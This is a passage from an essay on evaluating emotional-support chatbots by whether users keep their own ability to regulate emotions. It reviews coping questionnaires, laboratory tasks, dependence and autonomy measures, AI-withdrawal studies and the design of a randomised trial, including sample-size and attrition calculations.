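A regulator that required randomised trials would still have to decide what the trials should measure. Suppose the woman who argued with her manager and one of her colleagues each use a chatbot for three months. Both feel calmer after most conversations, give it five stars and spend forty minutes a night on it, so the company's figures for them are identical. But the woman has learned to see arguments differently without help, while her colleague has stopped trying to.

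### What ratings and usage figures miss

A mood rating after a conversation reflects both what the user did and what the chatbot did for her. Satisfaction ratings have the same problem, since people can be equally pleased with a chatbot that teaches them to manage their emotions and one that does it for them. Time spent with the chatbot is ambiguous too, because people's ability to regulate their own emotions can improve or decline with either heavy or light use.

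*Beyond Feeling Better* (Wang, Young and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that everything a company could record during conversations, including each message, reply and change in mood, is compatible with users becoming either more or less capable between conversations. This doesn't show that any real chatbot has either effect, but it does show that collecting more data of the same kind won't settle the question.

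A useful test has to take place when the app isn't available. It also has to compare users with similar people who never had the app, because people's ability to cope changes for other reasons too.

### Questionnaires about coping

The Difficulties in Emotion Regulation Scale has 36 statements, such as "When I am upset, I have difficulty focusing on other things", which people rate from 1 (almost never) to 5 (almost always). The statements cover failing to notice, understand or accept feelings, as well as acting on impulse, losing sight of goals and lacking strategies that help. According to *Translation, validation and extended factor models*, thousands of studies have used the scale.

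The statements don't mention whether someone had help, which was the problem with using a short version of the scale in the Purrble trial. Researchers could ask people how they cope when they can't use an app, but anyone who always has it would have to guess. Scores also correlate with distress. *Adverse Childhood Experiences and Psychological Correlates in College Students* cites research on adults with severe mental health problems in which scores correlated with symptoms of depression (0.45) and anxiety (0.44). Someone's score may therefore improve partly because they are less depressed or anxious.

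The Emotion Regulation Questionnaire is shorter, with six statements about reappraisal and four about hiding feelings. It measures habits rather than ability. Someone whose chatbot writes reappraisals for her every night might agree that she controls her emotions by changing how she thinks, which would raise her score. *Childhood maltreatment and emotion regulation in everyday life* reports that people who say they habitually reappraise do so more in daily life, but also ruminate and hide their feelings more. The reappraisal score may therefore also partly reflect how often people try to manage their feelings.

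Researchers can also measure confidence with questions such as "How confident are you in being able to change your emotions?", which appears in *A Test and Extension of Lane and Terry's (2000) Conceptual Model*. Confidence is worth measuring for its own sake, but people can be wrong about what they can do.

### Daily life and the laboratory

Asking people how they feel several times a day avoids some of the problems of relying on memory. In *Affective Instability in Daily Life Is Predicted by Resting Heart Rate Variability*, a handheld device prompted people ten times a day for a week to rate six feelings. A researcher could also ask what had upset them, what they did about it and whether they used an app, then see how quickly they recovered on days when they didn't use one. However, the ratings of someone who had a quiet week look much like those of someone who coped well. Ten prompts a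 day also help people notice their feelings, which they would otherwise have to do on their own.

In a laboratory, researchers can show everyone the same upsetting material. Andrews, Dalgleish and colleagues (2023), in *Reappraisal capacity is unrelated to depressive and anxiety symptoms*, pooled six studies in which 512 people watched distressing real-life footage and tried to reappraise it. People with more symptoms of depression or anxiety felt no worse after reappraising than people with fewer. They may have the skill but not use it at home, or the task may not test what they find hard.

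The largest comparison of these measures suggests that they have very little in common. Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature*, analysed 40 brain-imaging datasets covering 2,175 people. Questionnaire scores for reappraisal had a correlation of 0.05 with people's self-rated success at reappraising in the scanner, so one measure accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in the other. In three studies that also asked people how good they were at reappraisal, their answers had the same correlation with their success. Brain scans don't solve this problem, because activity in the regions that researchers usually associate with regulation didn't track either measure.

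One explanation is that the tasks test only part of the skill. Researchers tell participants when and how to regulate, so participants don't have to notice a feeling or choose a strategy themselves. Sicorello and colleagues suggest that regulating well in real life may depend more on those earlier steps than on carrying out a reappraisal unusually well. The tasks are also better at producing an effect in nearly everyone than at ranking people by ability.

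A trial of an app can compare the averages of two large groups, so it can use a task that is poor at telling individuals apart, provided the task responds to the skill at all. I would leave out any instructions on regulating emotion, so that participants have to notice what they feel, choose a strategy, carry it out and monitor whether it works. Researchers could ask them to give a speech at short notice to an unfriendly panel, then leave them alone for twenty minutes without their phones and track how quickly they calm down. A speech differs from everyday stressors such as a row with a manager, and it will be less frightening the second time, so the trial would also need daily sampling and more than one kind of stressor.

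### A proposal to track ability as well as feeling

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed that researchers judge emotional chatbots by whether users keep or improve their ability to regulate emotions, cope with problems, make their own decisions and stay connected to other people. They call this "capability-sustaining emotional dialogue". They want studies to include breaks from the chatbot and the day the service changes or closes.

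One review searched a preprint server for papers on emotional support chatbots, empathetic dialogue and AI companions, and coded a random sample of 91. Of the 60 that built or evaluated a system, 57 aimed mainly at relief, two combined relief with building users' ability, and one aimed to improve the skills of peer counsellors. None of the 91 measured users' capability as an outcome or followed users over the long term.

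AI coded all the papers, using only their titles and abstracts. A paper that measured coping but mentioned it only in the main text would count as not measuring it, and the search would miss clinical trials published only in journals. The true figure is therefore probably above zero, though researchers would usually mention an outcome they considered central in the abstract.

Wang and colleagues also examined 300 replies from a standard collection of emotional support conversations. Suggestions made up 22 percent of the replies, and reappraisals, which help someone find another way to look at a problem, made up only 4 percent. A chatbot trained on those conversations would have many more examples of advice than of reappraisal.

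Their model describes a user at each conversation k with two separate quantities:

state = (e, c)

Here e is how she feels at the moment, and c is a list of four capacities: flexible regulation, active coping, autonomy and social connectedness. Her next state depends on her present one, the conversation and whatever happens to her in between:

next state = Φ(present state, conversation, stressors)

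The model treats mood (e) and capacity (c) as separate, so a conversation can improve her mood while lowering her capacity. Wang and colleagues call this the comfort trap. The function Φ is unknown, so the model can't make predictions yet. Researchers can mainly use it to work out what they would have to record.

Including stressors helps account for bad luck. Suppose a woman's capacity score falls from 60 to 57 in the month her mother dies, and the scores of similar people with similar losses usually fall to 50. She has done 7 points better than expected, but a company that looked only at her 3-point fall might conclude that its chatbot had harmed her.

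### What a dependence score of 0.6 means

Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer should improve a chatbot only within three limits:

dependence ≤ δ, autonomy ≥ α₀, change in social connection ≥ σ₀

The dependence measure is the share of emotional episodes that a person takes to the system. Suppose the woman has 20 episodes in a week that she does something about. She takes 12 to the chatbot, handles 5 alone and deals with 3 by talking to other people:

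dependence = 12 / (12 + 5 + 3) = 0.6

Despite its name, this measures reliance rather than dependence.

The autonomy measure covers decisions that involve a person's values, such as whether to confront her manager. A decision scores 1 if she freely sought or accepted the advice, her own goals directed it, and she assessed the result before using it. Otherwise it scores 0. She would score 1 if she asked for a draft email and rewrote half of it, and 0 if she sent the draft unread. Her autonomy score is the average across these decisions. The social measure is the change from start to end in how connected she feels to other people.

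Wang and colleagues don't regard reliance alone as harm, because a person can choose help freely and stay in charge of it, as she might with an accountant. They want researchers to interpret the dependence score alongside changes in capacity, control over decisions and access to human support.

A score of 0.6 could accompany either rising or falling capacity. The woman, who takes 12 of 20 episodes to the chatbot, might bring it her own explanation of each argument and ask what she has missed. By May, she might then handle the other eight episodes much better than she did in March. If she instead asks the chatbot to calm her the moment she feels tense, she might handle those eight worse.

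The score can rise because she is improving. If she learns to shrug off four of the five upsets she used to handle alone, they may no longer count as episodes, and her score would become 12 / (12 + 1 + 3) = 0.75. The same would happen if she forgot to report those four, since the app can count its own conversations but relies on her to report the other episodes.

A fixed upper limit therefore fits poorly with the rest of the proposal. A limit of 0.5 would restrict the woman who is learning as much as the one who is losing the skill. Wang and colleagues want users to be able to adjust the limits, which helps, but the score would be more useful for deciding when to test someone's coping than for limiting her conversations.

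### Taking the help away

Researchers have run this test on schoolwork. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students using an ordinary version of GPT-4 did 48 percent better than students without it. After losing access, they did 17 percent worse than students who had never had it. A tutoring version with safeguards raised performance by 127 percent during use and largely avoided the later harm. Both versions would have looked successful if the study had measured performance only while students had the AI.

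*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern after about fifteen minutes. The researchers gave some adults an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning and set three more. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57 percent of the final problems, compared with 74 percent for the controls. But the comparison was unfair because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and the assistant helped weak participants avoid exclusion.

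Their second experiment used a pretest to decide whom to exclude. Among 585 people, the gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71 against 77 percent), or 0.20 standard deviations. They also gave the controls a sidebar of worked solutions and removed it at the same time as the assistant, so that both groups lost some help. People who said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers did worst, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the controls. This last comparison is weaker because participants chose how to use the assistant.

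Learning to regulate emotions may differ from learning fractions, because people still get some practice when the app isn't at hand. Losing the app can also be upsetting in itself, which is much less of a problem with a maths assistant.

Some trials of emotional support follow people after the support ends. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes one that compared a 12-week AI platform for distressed students with group therapy and a waiting list. It reassessed everyone three months after treatment, so following people for that long is evidently feasible. But lower anxiety three months later doesn't show how someone handles a new upsetting event. To test that, researchers have to expose participants to one and observe how they respond.

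### A trial with three groups

Suppose researchers randomly assign adults to three groups for three months. The first group gets no emotional support system, the second gets a chatbot that soothes them as quickly as it can, and the third gets a chatbot that teaches reappraisal and gradually prompts them less. Near the end of the three months, everyone does a stressful task, and the chatbot groups may use their chatbots to recover. The researchers then withdraw both chatbots and give everyone a different task four weeks later. The scores below are invented, and higher scores mean better recovery.

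| Group | Score during use | Score after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 60 | 60 |
| Relief only | 70 | 55 |
| Teaching with fading help | 66 | 65 |

The relief chatbot looks best while people are using it. After withdrawal, compared with people who never had a chatbot, its users score 5 points lower and the teaching group scores 5 points higher.

Of the 15 points the relief group lost, only 5 are evidence of harm. The other 10 came from the chatbot's help, and losing them returns people to 60, where they would have been without it. If the group had fallen to exactly 60, the chatbot would have substituted for their own regulation without weakening it, and they would have had three easier months.

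The trial therefore needs a group without a system. Comparing only the two chatbots would show a gap of 10 points after withdrawal, but not whether teaching had helped people, relief had harmed them, or both.

### How many people, and who leaves

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, so that a 5-point difference is 0.2 standard deviations. That is about the size of the effect in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. The usual formula for comparing two groups gives

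people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, so it would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. Three groups of about 390 people add up to nearly 1,200. A trial with 45 people, like the pilot of the mindfulness chatbot described earlier, could detect only a very large effect.

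If one person in five drops out, the researchers need to recruit about 490 per group, or 1,470 in all. But extra recruits don't help if the people who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose four fifths of the relief group score 60 after withdrawal, the same as people who never had a chatbot, and the remaining fifth score 35:

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 35 = 55

If everyone in the struggling fifth quits, the average of those who remain is 60 and the harm disappears from the results. This could easily happen, since people who can't cope without the chatbot have the most reason to leave the trial or find another chatbot. In Williams and colleagues' Purrble trial, the response rate to weekly surveys fell about twice as fast among people with the toy as among those without it, although allowing for this made little difference to the results.

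Researchers can get more people to take the final test by paying them for it even if they skipped everything else. They should also count people who went back to a chatbot in the group they were assigned to, and report how many went back, because doing so may be a sign of dependence.

### Lost skill or missing the chatbot

A low score soon after withdrawal might mean that someone has lost a skill or is upset about losing the chatbot. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit communities around 19 occasions when companies changed, restricted or closed AI companions. Signs of anxiety, stress and suicidal thinking in people's posts rose immediately. The data show changes in communities' posts, and a shutdown may draw unusually distressed people to post, but the results are still a good reason to expect some distress in a trial.

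Their statistical model suggests how to separate the two explanations. In simplified form:

distress = usual level + earlier trend + jump at withdrawal + (change in trend × days since withdrawal)

If people are mainly missing the chatbot, their distress should rise sharply and then fall over the following weeks. If they have lost a skill, they should still handle new upsets badly after that initial distress has faded. So the researchers should test people in the first week and again in the fourth. A relief group that scored 55 in both weeks would be more worrying than one that scored 55 and then 60.

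Even that recovery would be ambiguous, because the second group might never have lost any skill, or might have lost some and regained it through four weeks of practice. To find out, the researchers could add a test during the three months of use, with participants leaving their phones at the door for an hour. Participants would know they were getting their phones back, so they would have little reason to grieve, and a low score would point to a weaker skill or low confidence. Asking about confidence just before the task would help tell those apart.

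Researchers should also tell participants at the start when their access to the system will end. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who were warned before an AI interaction ended felt less loss than those who weren't. Anyone in crisis should get help at once rather than wait for the final test. Researchers would probably have to exclude people at high risk of suicide, so they would learn little from the trial about some of the people who rely on chatbots most.

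### What a provider could change

The simplest change is to let users set the goal, including whether they want to be soothed tonight or to practise regulating their own emotions. No one has tested whether this makes them better at it.

A provider could also reduce its prompts over time and offer a hint before giving a complete reappraisal. The experiments on schoolwork give some support for hints, but for emotions, neither change has been tested against a version that keeps helping in full. Reducing prompts could also backfire if people stop practising because the prompts end before practice has become a habit. In interviews for *GenAI-DBT*, one participant doubted they would use the programme if they had to remember to do so. Wang and colleagues predict that chatbots designed to build coping will do better over time but provide equal or slightly less immediate relief, which is also untested.

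The most ambitious change is to make later coping part of what the system maximises, for instance as an extra term in LUCID's utility function. Nobody has tested an objective like this either, and it would be hard to learn from. If a listener copes well in June, the system would have to determine which of the several hundred songs she heard in spring helped. A badly designed measure could also reward the app for attracting people who already cope well.

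A company could avoid much of this difficulty by using how well people cope later to choose between whole versions of its app rather than between songs. It would ask for volunteers, randomly assign them to a version or to no app, and test them after a few weeks without the app. A company with a million users would need about 1,500 of them to take part.
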